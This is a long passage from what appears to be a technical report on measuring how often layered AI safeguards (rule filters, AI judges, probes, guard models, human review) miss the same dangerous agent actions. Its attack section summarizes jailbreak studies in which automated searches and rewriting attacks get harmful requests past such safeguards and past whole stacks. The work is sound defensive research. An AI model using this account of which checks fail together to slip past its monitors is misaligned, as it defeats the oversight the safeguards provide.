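The journal version, *Detecting and modeling critical dependence structures between random inputs of computer models* (Benoumechiara, Bousquet and colleagues, 2020), gives more detail on how much computation the method needs. In one example with ten inputs, choosing the first pair takes 450 quantile estimates, the second 1,760 and the third 3,870, and each estimate needs many runs of the model. The paper suggests using a fast approximation of the model and asking experts for rough limits, such as whether a correlation is positive or negative. A safeguard stack needs no such approximation because each calculation is a small linear program. Expert limits would still help, since an analyst can add "not negatively dependent" to the program as the constraint q_ij ≥ p_i p_j.

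## Measured joint failures of AI safeguards and the ranking they give

Yang tested five safeguards on the same 1,119 agent actions and recorded which safeguards missed each one, so the data can show whether a ranking would have led to the right test. The safeguards should have blocked 560 of these actions, such as commands that leak credentials or destroy data, and all the misses below are out of those 560. No attacker adapted to the safeguards, so the results describe ordinary dangerous actions, not attacks designed to beat these safeguards.

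The rule layer has 174 text patterns. The four AI judges are GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude (Haiku, Opus and Sonnet). Each safeguard answers allow, warn, block or review. Allow and warn count as misses because the action would go ahead. Review passes the action to a human, but the study had no human reviewer, so Yang scored every result twice, counting review first as a catch and then as a miss.

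| Safeguard | Misses if escalation is a catch | Misses if escalation is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 75 (13.4%) | 78 (13.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 (1.4%) | 55 (9.8%) |
| Haiku | 59 (10.5%) | 76 (13.6%) |
| Opus | 59 (10.5%) | 61 (10.9%) |
| Sonnet | 95 (17.0%) | 107 (19.1%) |

The next table gives the joint misses for all ten pairs. The φ values, calculated from these counts, agree with the ranges Yang reports.

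| Pair | Joint misses (escalation a catch) | φ | Joint misses (escalation a miss) | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 0.02 | 14 | 0.05 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | −0.02 | 7 | −0.02 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 10 | −0.04 | 14 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 6 | 0.25 | 31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 0.25 | 27 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 5 | 0.15 | 32 | 0.33 |
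| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.45 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 43 | 0.51 | 52 | 0.50 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 | 0.60 | 53 | 0.60 |

The rule layer's misses are nearly independent of every judge's, while the judges tend to miss the same cases. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to cases that are hard for all of them, depending on the scoring and the measure of difficulty. The data can't show what causes the rest.

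Yang also converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent safeguards that would let through the same share of cases if each had the pair's average miss rate. For a pair, the formula is:

n = ln(q_ij) / ln(√(p_i p_j))

Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5% of cases. If their misses were independent, they would miss 1.1% of cases together and count as two layers. They miss 5.2% together, so they count as 1.32 layers. When escalations are counted as catches, judge pairs range from 1.21 to 1.57 layers and rule–judge pairs from 1.80 to 2.13. When escalations are counted as misses, judge pairs range from 1.22 to 1.44 layers and rule–judge pairs from 1.86 to 2.09, and all four judges together count as only 1.65 layers.

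If two safeguards have different miss rates, even total overlap gives a value above 1. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5 the minimum is 1.36, so their 1.80 is only 0.44 above total overlap, rather than 0.80.

### Which test would have helped most?

Yang doesn't calculate risk intervals, but the published counts are enough to do so. For a stack of the rule layer, Haiku and Opus, with escalations counted as catches, the risk interval without any joint test is [0, 10.5%]. The table shows how each joint test would have changed that interval, and what a developer would have predicted by assuming that the two safeguards in the pair fail independently of each other.

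| Pair tested | Measured joint miss rate | Risk interval | Reduction | Predicted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 1.3% | [0, 1.3%] | 88% | 87% |
| Rules and Haiku | 1.6% | [0, 1.6%] | 85% | 87% |
| Haiku and Opus | 5.2% | [0, 5.2%] | 51% | 89% |

Pinching to independence again ranks the pair with the lowest separate miss rates first, here the two judges, but testing that pair narrows the interval least. A developer who expected judges to share mistakes, even without knowing how often, would have started with a rule–judge pair.

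Once the developer has tested the rule layer with Opus, the other two tests don't narrow the interval for the share of cases that get past the rule layer, Haiku and Opus. With all three joint rates, the interval is still [0, 1.3%], or 0 to 7 cases. The true count is at least 4, because 26 cases got past all three Claude judges and the rule layer caught 22 of them. The other 4 got past all four safeguards, including these three. The true count is therefore between 4 and 7.

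Multiplying the three separate miss rates predicts 0.8 cases, less than a quarter of the real number, because the two judges share many misses. The rule layer is nearly independent of each judge.

Estimating the joint failure rate by fitting a standard statistical model to measurements of every pair can also give too low a figure. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on the same 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted 2.1%, and one fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such failures, but the gap is a good reason to report an interval when nobody has tested the whole stack.

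### Escalations can change the first choice

The way Yang scores escalations hardly affects the results for the stack of three. If escalations count as misses, the baseline becomes [0, 10.9%] and the order of the pairs stays the same, with reductions of 89% for the rule layer with Opus, 77% for the rule layer with Haiku and 43% for the two judges.

How many escalated actions the human stops matters much more in the full stack of five, because GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The baseline is [0, 1.4%] if the human stops all 47 and [0, 9.8%] if the human stops none.

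| Pair tested | Reduction if escalation is a catch | Reduction if escalation is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 75% | 82% |
| Rules and Opus | 13% | 87% |
| Rules and Haiku | 0% | 75% |
| Rules and Sonnet | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 38% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 25% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 25% | 51% |
| Haiku and Opus | 0% | 36% |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 0% | 5% |
| Opus and Sonnet | 0% | 4% |

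A rule–judge pair comes first whether or not escalations count as catches, but the best judge to test with the rules is GPT-5.5 if they do and Opus if they don't. When escalations count as catches, GPT-5.5 is so strong that a test without it can hardly narrow the interval.

The table also shows why multiplication-equivalent layers aren't a good way to rank tests. When escalations count as catches, the rule layer and Sonnet have the highest score of any pair, 2.13 layers, yet testing them gives a reduction of 0%. They tend to miss different cases, but each misses so many that both miss the same 10 cases, while GPT-5.5 on its own misses only 8.

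When escalations count as catches, only 2 cases got past both the rule layer and GPT-5.5, and those 2 also got past the three Claude judges. On these actions, the Claude judges therefore caught nothing that the rule layer, GPT-5.5 and a perfect human reviewer would have missed together. But human reviewers make mistakes, and one who wrongly approved a fifth of GPT-5.5's escalations would raise GPT-5.5's effective miss rate from 1.4% to about 3.1%. Yang lists five conclusions that change with the scoring, and in all five, counting escalations as catches favors the judge that escalates most.

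### How much can seven misses in 560 show?

The joint miss rate of 1.3% for the rule layer and Opus comes from just seven cases. The next table gives exact 95% intervals for the three joint rates, and the reduction that remains if the true rate is at the upper limit.

| Pair tested | Joint misses | 95% interval for the joint rate | Reduction at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 0.5–2.6% | 76% |
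| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 0.7–3.0% | 71% |
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 3.5–7.4% | 30% |

A developer can therefore rely on a reduction of about 76% from the best test, not 88%. Both figures assume that Opus's own miss rate is 10.5%, which is also an estimate, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 13%.

The pair of judges still ranks last, because the lower limit for its joint rate, 3.5%, is above the upper limits for both other pairs. But 560 cases are too few to tell which rule–judge pair is better, since the intervals for those two pairs overlap almost completely and a difference of two misses could easily be chance.

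In the stack of five, the 75% reduction for the rule layer and GPT-5.5 is much less certain. Two joint misses in 560 are compatible with a true joint miss rate as high as 1.3%, which is close to GPT-5.5's own measured miss rate of 1.4%.

Adding test cases would improve these estimates slowly. With four times as many cases and the same joint miss rate for the rule layer and Opus, there would be 28 joint misses in 2,240 cases. The upper limit on the joint miss rate would fall from 2.6% to 1.8%, and the secured reduction would rise from 76% to 83%.

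If a test finds no joint misses in n cases, the upper end of the 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). One of Yang's three sets of cases had 129 dangerous actions, and none got past both the rule layer and any judge. The joint miss rate could still be as high as 2.8%, which is slightly above the upper limit for 7 joint misses in 560 cases.

The table shows how many cases without a joint miss are needed to show a given reduction from the 10.5% baseline. The last column gives the chance of seeing no joint misses in that many cases if the true joint rate is 1.25%, the rate Yang measured for the rule layer and Opus.

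| Reduction to secure | Joint rate to rule out | Cases needed with no joint miss | Chance of no joint miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 69 | 42% |
| 75% | 2.6% | 139 | 17% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 349 | 1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 699 | Below 0.1% |

Srivastava's trial numbers use a one-sided limit, which needs about a fifth fewer cases than a two-sided one. With either limit, a developer who plans on seeing no joint misses will probably see at least one, even with a pair as good as this one. A larger test that allows for a few joint misses is safer.

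### The result depends on the mix of cases

The mix of test cases adds uncertainty beyond sampling error, because Yang combined three sets that suit different safeguards. The rule layer missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions in a set about cloud services and similar systems, which its patterns don't cover well. Those were most of its 75 misses. Yang's figures imply that Opus missed only 1 of the same 87 actions and Haiku only 4. Combining a set that is hard for the rules with sets that are harder for the judges makes the rules' and judges' misses look less related.

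In the largest set, with 344 dangerous actions, φ was 0.11 for the rule layer with Opus and 0.16 with Haiku. The rule layer missed 21 actions, fewer than either judge, so the baseline interval for the stack of three would be [0, 6.1%]. Six actions got past both the rules and Opus, and seven got past both the rules and Haiku. Measuring the first pair would therefore narrow the interval by 71% and the second by 67%, instead of 88% and 85%. The two judges shared about 21 misses, as many as the rule layer missed in total, so testing the judges together wouldn't narrow the interval.

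The order is the same as before, but the project had also used this set to find and fix gaps in the rules, so someone with a newly written rule layer shouldn't expect a miss rate as low as 6.1%.

Yang also ran the rule layer and three Claude judges on 558 risky code snippets from another team. With escalations counted as misses, the rule layer missed 431 and the judges missed 336 to 407 each. On a scale where 0 is total overlap and 1 is independence, rule–judge pairs scored 0.43 to 0.49 and judge pairs scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rule layer still overlapped less with the judges than they did with each other, but it was no longer close to independent.

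Changing the model version affected individual miss rates more than it affected dependence. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the original 560 actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Yet when Yang collected new answers from fixed versions, φ was between −0.05 and 0.04 for rule–judge pairs and between 0.34 and 0.58 for judge pairs, with escalations counted as misses. This suggests that a range for φ may carry over to a new model better than a joint miss rate does. The Opus results in the main data mix two versions, because Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Opus 5.

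### Evidence from other AI systems

Other studies give ranges for φ without using Yang's data. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. φ between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

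A developer could have used this range before running any test on Haiku and Opus. Each has a miss rate of 10.5%, so the range implies a joint miss rate between 2.6% and 6.8%. That is a reduction of 36% to 75%, which includes the measured 51%. Testing the rule layer with either judge would therefore have been the better choice as long as φ for that pair was below about 0.12. However, Kohli's questions are not about dangerous actions, and the judges got about a third of them wrong, so the close match with Yang may be partly luck.

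Using judges from different companies doesn't seem to reduce joint failures much. Yang also ran a DeepSeek judge on 431 of the dangerous actions. Its φ with the other judges was between 0.27 and 0.44 when escalations counted as catches, compared with 0.06 with the rule layer. In Chen's smaller set of 15 models, the average error correlation on a mix of tasks was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families. On a harder set of questions, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

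Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that a lower correlation may not lower the joint miss rate. They measured how often two models accept the same false claim, using 15 models from five families. Most of their tests used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the joint error rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing that two models come from different families does little to help rank their pair.

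In the same study, the weaker model rejected an average of 39% of the better model's errors for one kind of probe and 43% for the other, below the 51% for Haiku and Opus. This share corresponds to the reduction for a pair that includes the best safeguard.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to put a lower limit on shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about two opposite statements, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both statements in the same 6 of 100 pairs, they share errors on at least 6% of the false claims.

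For safeguards, a similar check could rule out a joint test of two judges with little effort, by showing that they share more misses than the best safeguard in the stack has in total. But the check finds only errors that make a model contradict itself. On three of the four datasets where the researchers ran it, it found 5% to 39% of the errors that probes shared.

Not every correlation between models can stand in for φ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Ranking depends on how often both safeguards fail, which this rate doesn't measure. For two yes-or-no safeguards, the rate would always be 100%, because each can miss in only one way. The paper's more useful result is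 that accurate models make more similar mistakes even when they come from different companies, so better judges may also be more dependent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Those errors are distances between a forecast and the outcome, not yes-or-no misses, so putting 0.8 into the formula for φ would also be a mistake here.

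Software written by AI agents shows a different failure pattern. Of the 48 programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 27 never failed in a million test cases. The other 21 form 210 pairs. In 121 of these pairs, φ was exactly 1, meaning that both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in another 56 it was zero or less. Using different programming languages or coding agents didn't prevent identical failures. Many programs made the same geometry mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

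Two rule filters that coding agents write from one specification might behave the same way, and an average φ would be a poor guess for them. A joint test may not reduce the uncertainty if both filters contain the same mistake, but may remove nearly all of it if they don't. Reading the code for shared mistakes first could take less work than a joint test.

The next table collects the ranges that could reasonably stand in for φ.

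| Kind of pair | φ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and AI judge | −0.04 to 0.05 | Yang |
| Two AI judges, dangerous actions | 0.15 to 0.60 | Yang |
| Two AI judges, sentence questions | 0.16 to 0.60 | Kohli |
| Two AI-written programs that both sometimes fail | Exactly 1 for 58% of pairs, zero or less for 27% | *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* |

The first range is narrow, but it is the least certain because it comes from one rule layer and a favorable mix of cases. Widening it to −0.05 to 0.2 would allow for the higher values in Yang's individual sets of cases. The predicted reduction for the rule layer and Opus would then be 67% to 92%, which overlaps with the 36% to 75% for the two judges. The rule–judge pair would probably still be the better choice.

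### Failure modes shared by alignment techniques

For methods that try to make the model itself safe, there are arguments about shared failures but few measurements. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai compare seven such techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail:

- the technique costs too much to use
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
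- the model pretends to be aligned during training
- AI systems collude
- narrow training causes broad misbehavior
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it
- the model generalizes from its training in a dangerous way

Three of the techniques train a model on feedback, one from people, one from another AI, and one from a supervisor weaker than the model ("weak-to-strong" training). In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The counts below come from the paper's discussion of each technique.

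| Pair of techniques | Shared failure conditions, out of seven |
|---|---|
| AI feedback and weak-to-strong training | 6 |
| Human feedback and AI feedback | 5 |
| Human feedback and weak-to-strong training | 5 |
| Human feedback and debate | 4 |
| Human feedback and representation engineering | 2 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 |

Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, dangerous generalization. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining the two, although nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

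The counts treat all seven conditions as equally likely and equally damaging. But two techniques that share one condition that often occurs could fail together more often than two that share six rare ones. Debate and representation engineering share the fewest conditions, yet they may not have the lowest joint failure rate, so they may not be the best pair to test first. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it can't supply a value for φ. It is more useful for designing a joint test, because it suggests which conditions to include.

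### Pairs that still lack a measured joint miss rate

Yang names several gaps: human reviewers, judges that aren't general-purpose chat models, and fixed rules that don't rely on text patterns, such as limits on which tools an agent may use. Ghanem adds that nobody has directly measured joint failure across AI systems that write, defend and test the same software.

There also seems to be no published joint miss rate for a probe and a separate classifier guarding the same model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two appear to pick up complementary signals, and that combining them can resist attacks better than either alone. That makes the pair promising to test. This result doesn't conflict with Gorbett and colleagues' finding that probes share errors, because that finding came from comparing probes on two different models.

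Human review is probably the most important gap, since many stacks send their doubtful cases to a person. The closest evidence comes from *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), in which people and four AI models tried to spot fake legal evidence in 999 images. The correlation between human and AI correctness was 0.26 to 0.34, lower than the 0.66 to 0.84 between the AI models. However, people were less independent of the models than Yang's rule layer was of the judges.

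In the earlier stack of four, the estimated reduction for AI judge A and human reviewer D was 30% to 70%, based on a guessed φ between 0 and 0.2. If the image study's correlations applied instead, the reduction would be only 2% to 18%, and the pair could rank below the two AI judges. Spotting fake images is very different from reviewing an agent's actions, so neither range is reliable enough to show whether the human reviewer belongs in the first test.

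## How attackers and test design change a measured dependence

Pinching treats the joint miss rate of two safeguards as a fixed number that a test can measure. That is reasonable for a fixed set of cases, such as the dangerous actions in Yang's data, where no attacker was trying to beat the safeguards. A real attacker chooses what to send and can change it after seeing what the safeguards block. The joint miss rate then depends on the attack, the model behind the safeguards, and what the testers count as a success.

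Alotaibi and Ahmed measured these effects on two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama-2-7B. They put seven safeguards around each model:

- a guard model, which is a separate AI classifier that checks requests and answers
- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the protected model finds improbable
- a token-anomaly filter, which blocks text with unusual surface features
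- two probes, which read the protected model's internal activity at an early and a middle layer
- a refusal prompt, which is a standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- an aggregator, which gives the model several slightly altered copies of a request and goes with the majority response

For each of 100 harmful behaviors, an automated search tried many wordings of the request and kept the ones that worked best. The researchers ran a separate search against each safeguard, adapted to it, and repeated everything three times with different random choices. The results below are for Vicuna unless stated otherwise.

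### Three ways to fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed's main point is that "these two safeguards fail together" can refer to three different quantities.

| Quantity | Setup | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared behaviors | The attacker works on each safeguard separately, usually with different inputs | Behaviors for which both attacks succeed |
| Shared inputs | Both safeguards receive the same inputs | Inputs that get past both |
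| Assembled stack | The attacker works on the whole stack at once | Behaviors for which the attack succeeds |

The interval formulas need the shared-input rate, because q_ij is the share of cases that both safeguards miss. The shared-behavior rate can't replace it, even as an upper or lower limit.

For example, suppose an attacker finds inputs that get past A for all 100 behaviors and inputs that get past B for all 100, but none of these inputs would get past both. The shared-behavior rate is 100% and the shared-input rate is 0%. Now suppose an unreliable attack succeeds against A only for the first 50 behaviors and against B only for the last 50, but every input it finds would get past both safeguards. The shared-behavior rate is now 0% and the shared-input rate is 100%. A developer who put that 0% into the formula would conclude that nothing can get past the stack.

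It is easy to measure shared behaviors and then describe the safeguards as failing on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed say an earlier version of their own study made this mistake.

### The attack alone produces a high correlation

For shared behaviors, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model. Two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards had a similar correlation, 0.620 on average. Only the behaviors, the attack and the grading can explain that correlation, so the φ values for the pairs are not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

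Five of the 15 pairs had a φ above 0.620, the level that the attack produces alone, but the highest exceeded it by only 0.026. The 95% intervals for each pair's φ were typically about 0.34 wide, so none of these pairs is clearly above that level. The six pairs with the guard model had a φ of 0.11 or less, mainly because the guard blocked almost everything, which left little variation to correlate.

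The safeguards are still far from independent. But a developer can't use these φ values to rank the pairs, because they can't show whether a pair shares a weakness specific to that pair.

Most of the association comes from differences in how hard the behaviors are to get out of the model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each behavior succeeded against the unprotected model, the average φ for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. A second statistical method attributed 83% of the association to difficulty. But by the first method, the share was only 34% on Llama-2, and 48% on Vicuna under a different kind of attack.

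The comparison also needs several runs. On Llama-2, where the attack succeeded for only about 15 of the 100 behaviors, three runs gave three estimates of the no-safeguard correlation, one for each pair of runs: 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. No pair of safeguards exceeded the 0.50 from the first two runs, but eight pairs exceeded the average of 0.30 after the third run was added. Developers want attacks to succeed rarely, and φ is hardest to estimate when they do.

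### Harder cases can raise the joint miss rate and lower φ

The risk interval depends on how often both safeguards miss, whatever the reason, but the reason matters when a developer applies a measured rate to a different mix of cases.

In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard cases, the joint miss rate was 0.0082 and φ was about 0.05. Suppose an attacker sends only the hard cases, of which A misses 9% and B misses 18%. The joint miss rate nearly doubles to 0.0162, but φ falls to zero because the cases no longer differ in difficulty. A developer who checked only φ would think the situation had improved.

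Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, look for the mix of cases that makes two redundant programs fail together most. Their approach assumes that the two fail independently once the case is given, as A and B do here. Two of their limits carry over to safeguards:

- If B misses no kind of case more than 18% of the time, the joint miss rate is at most 0.18 times A's miss rate, whatever the mix.
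- If each safeguard is at most k times as likely to miss the hardest case as the easiest, the joint miss rate is at most (k + 1)² / 4k times the independent product.

A and B each miss hard cases nine times as often as easy ones, so k is 9 and the joint miss rate is at most about 2.8 times the product of their miss rates. If k were 100, the limit would be more than 25 times the product. Calculating either limit requires an estimate of how often the safeguards miss the hardest cases, and Bishop and Strigini say there is no credible way yet to estimate difficulty for a specific safety application. A developer can test a safeguard on several known kinds of attack, but an attacker may find a harder kind.

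### Some safeguards fail together because they do nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 final prompts, taken from all their searches in one of the three runs. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the prompts, so both counted as missing whenever the model gave a harmful answer. Four of the seven safeguards let the model's own answer through for at least 770 of the 800 prompts.

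Without a run on the unprotected model for comparison, a tester could easily mistake this for a deep weakness that the two safeguards share. The researchers therefore recommend including the unprotected model in every such test.

Counting blocked prompts can mislead in the other direction. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so the model's record of harmful answers was almost the same with the probe as without it (φ = 0.965).

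The guard model was the exception on Vicuna. It blocked 786 of the 800 prompts, and only 1.4% of the 800 led to a harmful answer. With the guard in the stack, the risk interval for these prompts is [0, 0.014] even before a joint test.

### The assembled stack fails more often than separate tests predict

The next table compares the share of behaviors for which every separate attack succeeded with the share for which an attack on the assembled stack succeeded.

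| Stack | Every separate attack succeeds | Attack on assembled stack succeeds | Attack on strongest member succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Six, without the guard model | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Two probes | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

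The full stack failed too rarely for a useful comparison. In the other five rows, the failure rate predicted from the separate attacks was 0.07 to 0.10 below the assembled stack's actual rate, a gap that chance would not easily explain. The prediction was also too low on Llama-2, where the six-member stack failed for 6.3% of behaviors and the predicted rate was 1.3%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards. Some interactions are clearly real, because the refusal prompt and the aggregator change what the model does. Tested separately on 100 harmless requests, the safeguards refused 60 between them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

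However, randomness in the attack could explain much of the gap for the pairs. Each run against the unprotected model succeeded for about 74% of behaviors, and two runs correlated at 0.62. The share for which both runs succeed is therefore about:

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

Requiring two separate attacks to succeed lowers the figure by 7 percentage points even when there are no safeguards to interact. That is about the size of the gap for all four pairs. This explanation also fits the pair of filters, which blocked almost nothing and so had little chance to interact. Whatever the cause of the gap, a figure built from separate attacks is too low.

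A shared-input test does better for that pair. The likelihood filter blocked none of the 800 shared prompts, so the joint miss rate equals the token-anomaly filter's own miss rate, 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the assembled pair. The same reasoning gives 0.71 for the two probes, which had a rate of 0.75 when assembled.

On a fixed set of inputs, a stack of filters can't miss more than its strongest member does. The upper end of the risk interval is therefore guaranteed only for the inputs tested, and an attack on the whole stack produces new ones. In the last column of the table, all four assembled pairs did slightly worse than their stronger member alone, by 0.003 to 0.027, though differences this small could come from luck in the search.

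### A different attack can change which safeguard is strongest

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the study with a second kind of attack, in which another AI model reads the target's reply and rewrites the request. This attack tried about a thirtieth as many candidates per behavior as the first.

| Safeguard | Success of search attack | Success of rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 |
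| Refusal prompt | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Aggregator | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Middle-layer probe | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| No safeguard | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The second attack's smaller budget probably explains why the attack did worse against most safeguards, but the budget can't explain why the guard model let through six times as much under that attack. The researchers' explanation is that the guard recognizes the first attack's prompts as attempts to get around the rules, while the second attack makes the request itself look harmless.

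The refusal prompt is now the strongest safeguard, so a developer who pairs the strongest safeguard with each of the others would choose different tests depending on the attack. A developer who had run only the first attack would also have started from a baseline of [0, 0.03], which is too narrow for the second attack.

Even the sign of a dependence can change with the mix of attacks. The next table shows the share of requests that two of the safeguards admitted, whether or not the model answered them.

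| Kind of request | Likelihood filter misses | Middle-layer probe misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded by the search | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed unnatural text added | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| Plain harmful request | 100% | 11% | 11% |

The last column follows from the other two because the filter blocks either everything or nothing in each row. If the three kinds of request are equally common, the joint miss rate is 37% and φ is −0.22. If half the requests are of the first kind and half of the second, the joint miss rate is 50% and φ is 0.35. If an attacker uses only the first kind, every request gets past both safeguards.

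For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recommend testing intrusion detectors separately on each type of attack. The joint miss rate can be no higher than the average of the smaller of the two miss rates for each type, weighted by that type's share of attacks. With equal shares, this limit is 37% for the filter and the probe, compared with 63% when calculated from their overall miss rates alone. Testing by attack type can narrow the range of possible joint miss rates without a joint test. But Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control the mix of attack types, so the 37% limit holds only while the shares stay the same.

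The number of attempts also matters. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a comparison in which one attack had 392 tries per request and the other was scored on a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A joint miss rate per try therefore poorly predicts what a persistent attacker can achieve, and two pairs of safeguards are comparable only if the attacker had the same number of tries against each.

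### Grading errors

Testers usually use an AI grader to decide whether an answer is harmful. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the grader gave a different verdict on 4.7% of repeated calls with the same prompt. Two full gradings of identical answers correlated at 0.93, so even two safeguards with identical misses would appear to differ slightly. To reduce this problem, the researchers graded each distinct answer five times, took the majority verdict, and used it wherever the same answer appeared.

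The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. A second grader rated most of them harmful. Counting them as harmless would have lowered the attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards and raised the no-safeguard correlation from 0.620 to 0.685.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that a dedicated classifier flagged too many answers as harmful, while general-purpose language models missed too many. For the classifier, it suggests multiplying the reported success rate by precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. But in Alotaibi and Ahmed's sample of 618 answers, chosen mostly because they were hard to grade, the grader flagged 402 and a human annotator flagged 494. The grader's precision was 85%, so the correction would have reduced its count to 342, even further from the human's.

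A fuller correction uses both kinds of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from medical testing, which for harmful answers becomes:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Estimates of small joint miss rates are very sensitive to the grader's false alarms. The grader's detection rate is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Suppose a grader with a detection rate of 90% flags 2% of the answers in a joint test. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, the true joint miss rate is about 1.1%. If the developer knows only that the false-alarm rate is between 0 and 2%, the true joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2.2%.

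The formula works only if the grader's error rates are right for the answers in the test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated graders with human labels on 6,642 answers and found that accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the subject, and was often close to chance. Another grader had already flagged all these answers as harmful, so they were probably harder to judge than usual. Chouldechova and colleagues show that such differences can make two systems that both fail half the time appear to fail 46% and 60% of the time, even when the grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. An error that large could easily reverse the order of two pairs of safeguards.

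A developer should therefore check the grader against human labels for each attack separately. If a joint test produces only a few apparent joint misses, people can review all of them. This removes the false alarms, but to find harmful answers that the grader missed, people must also review a sample of the remaining answers.

Test material sometimes gives away the answer. When Yang showed a DeepSeek judge only the proposed actions, it missed 5 of the 87 dangerous ones in the cloud services set. When the judge also saw a human-written description of each action, it missed none. Its joint miss rate with any other safeguard would then have been zero because of descriptions it wouldn't have in real use.

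### Using a range of joint miss rates

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a measured dependence applies only to the combination of stack, attacker and protected model it was measured on. A joint test therefore narrows the risk interval only for the attack, model and safeguard versions tested.

A developer can allow for this by calculating a risk interval for each combination and reporting a range that covers them all. Suppose A is the strongest of three safeguards under two attacks, and the plausible joint miss rates are as follows, with reductions in brackets.

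| Rate | First attack | Second attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone (upper end of baseline) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A and B | 0.025 (50%) | 0.020 (75%) | 0.025 (69%) |
| A and C | 0.010 (80%) | 0.040 (50%) | 0.040 (50%) |

Under the first attack, A and C are the better pair to test. If attackers can choose between the two attacks, A and B are better, because the highest rate in each row sets the upper end of its range. Any mix of the two attacks gives a joint miss rate between the two values, so the range covers mixtures too. Sampling and grading errors would turn each value into a range.

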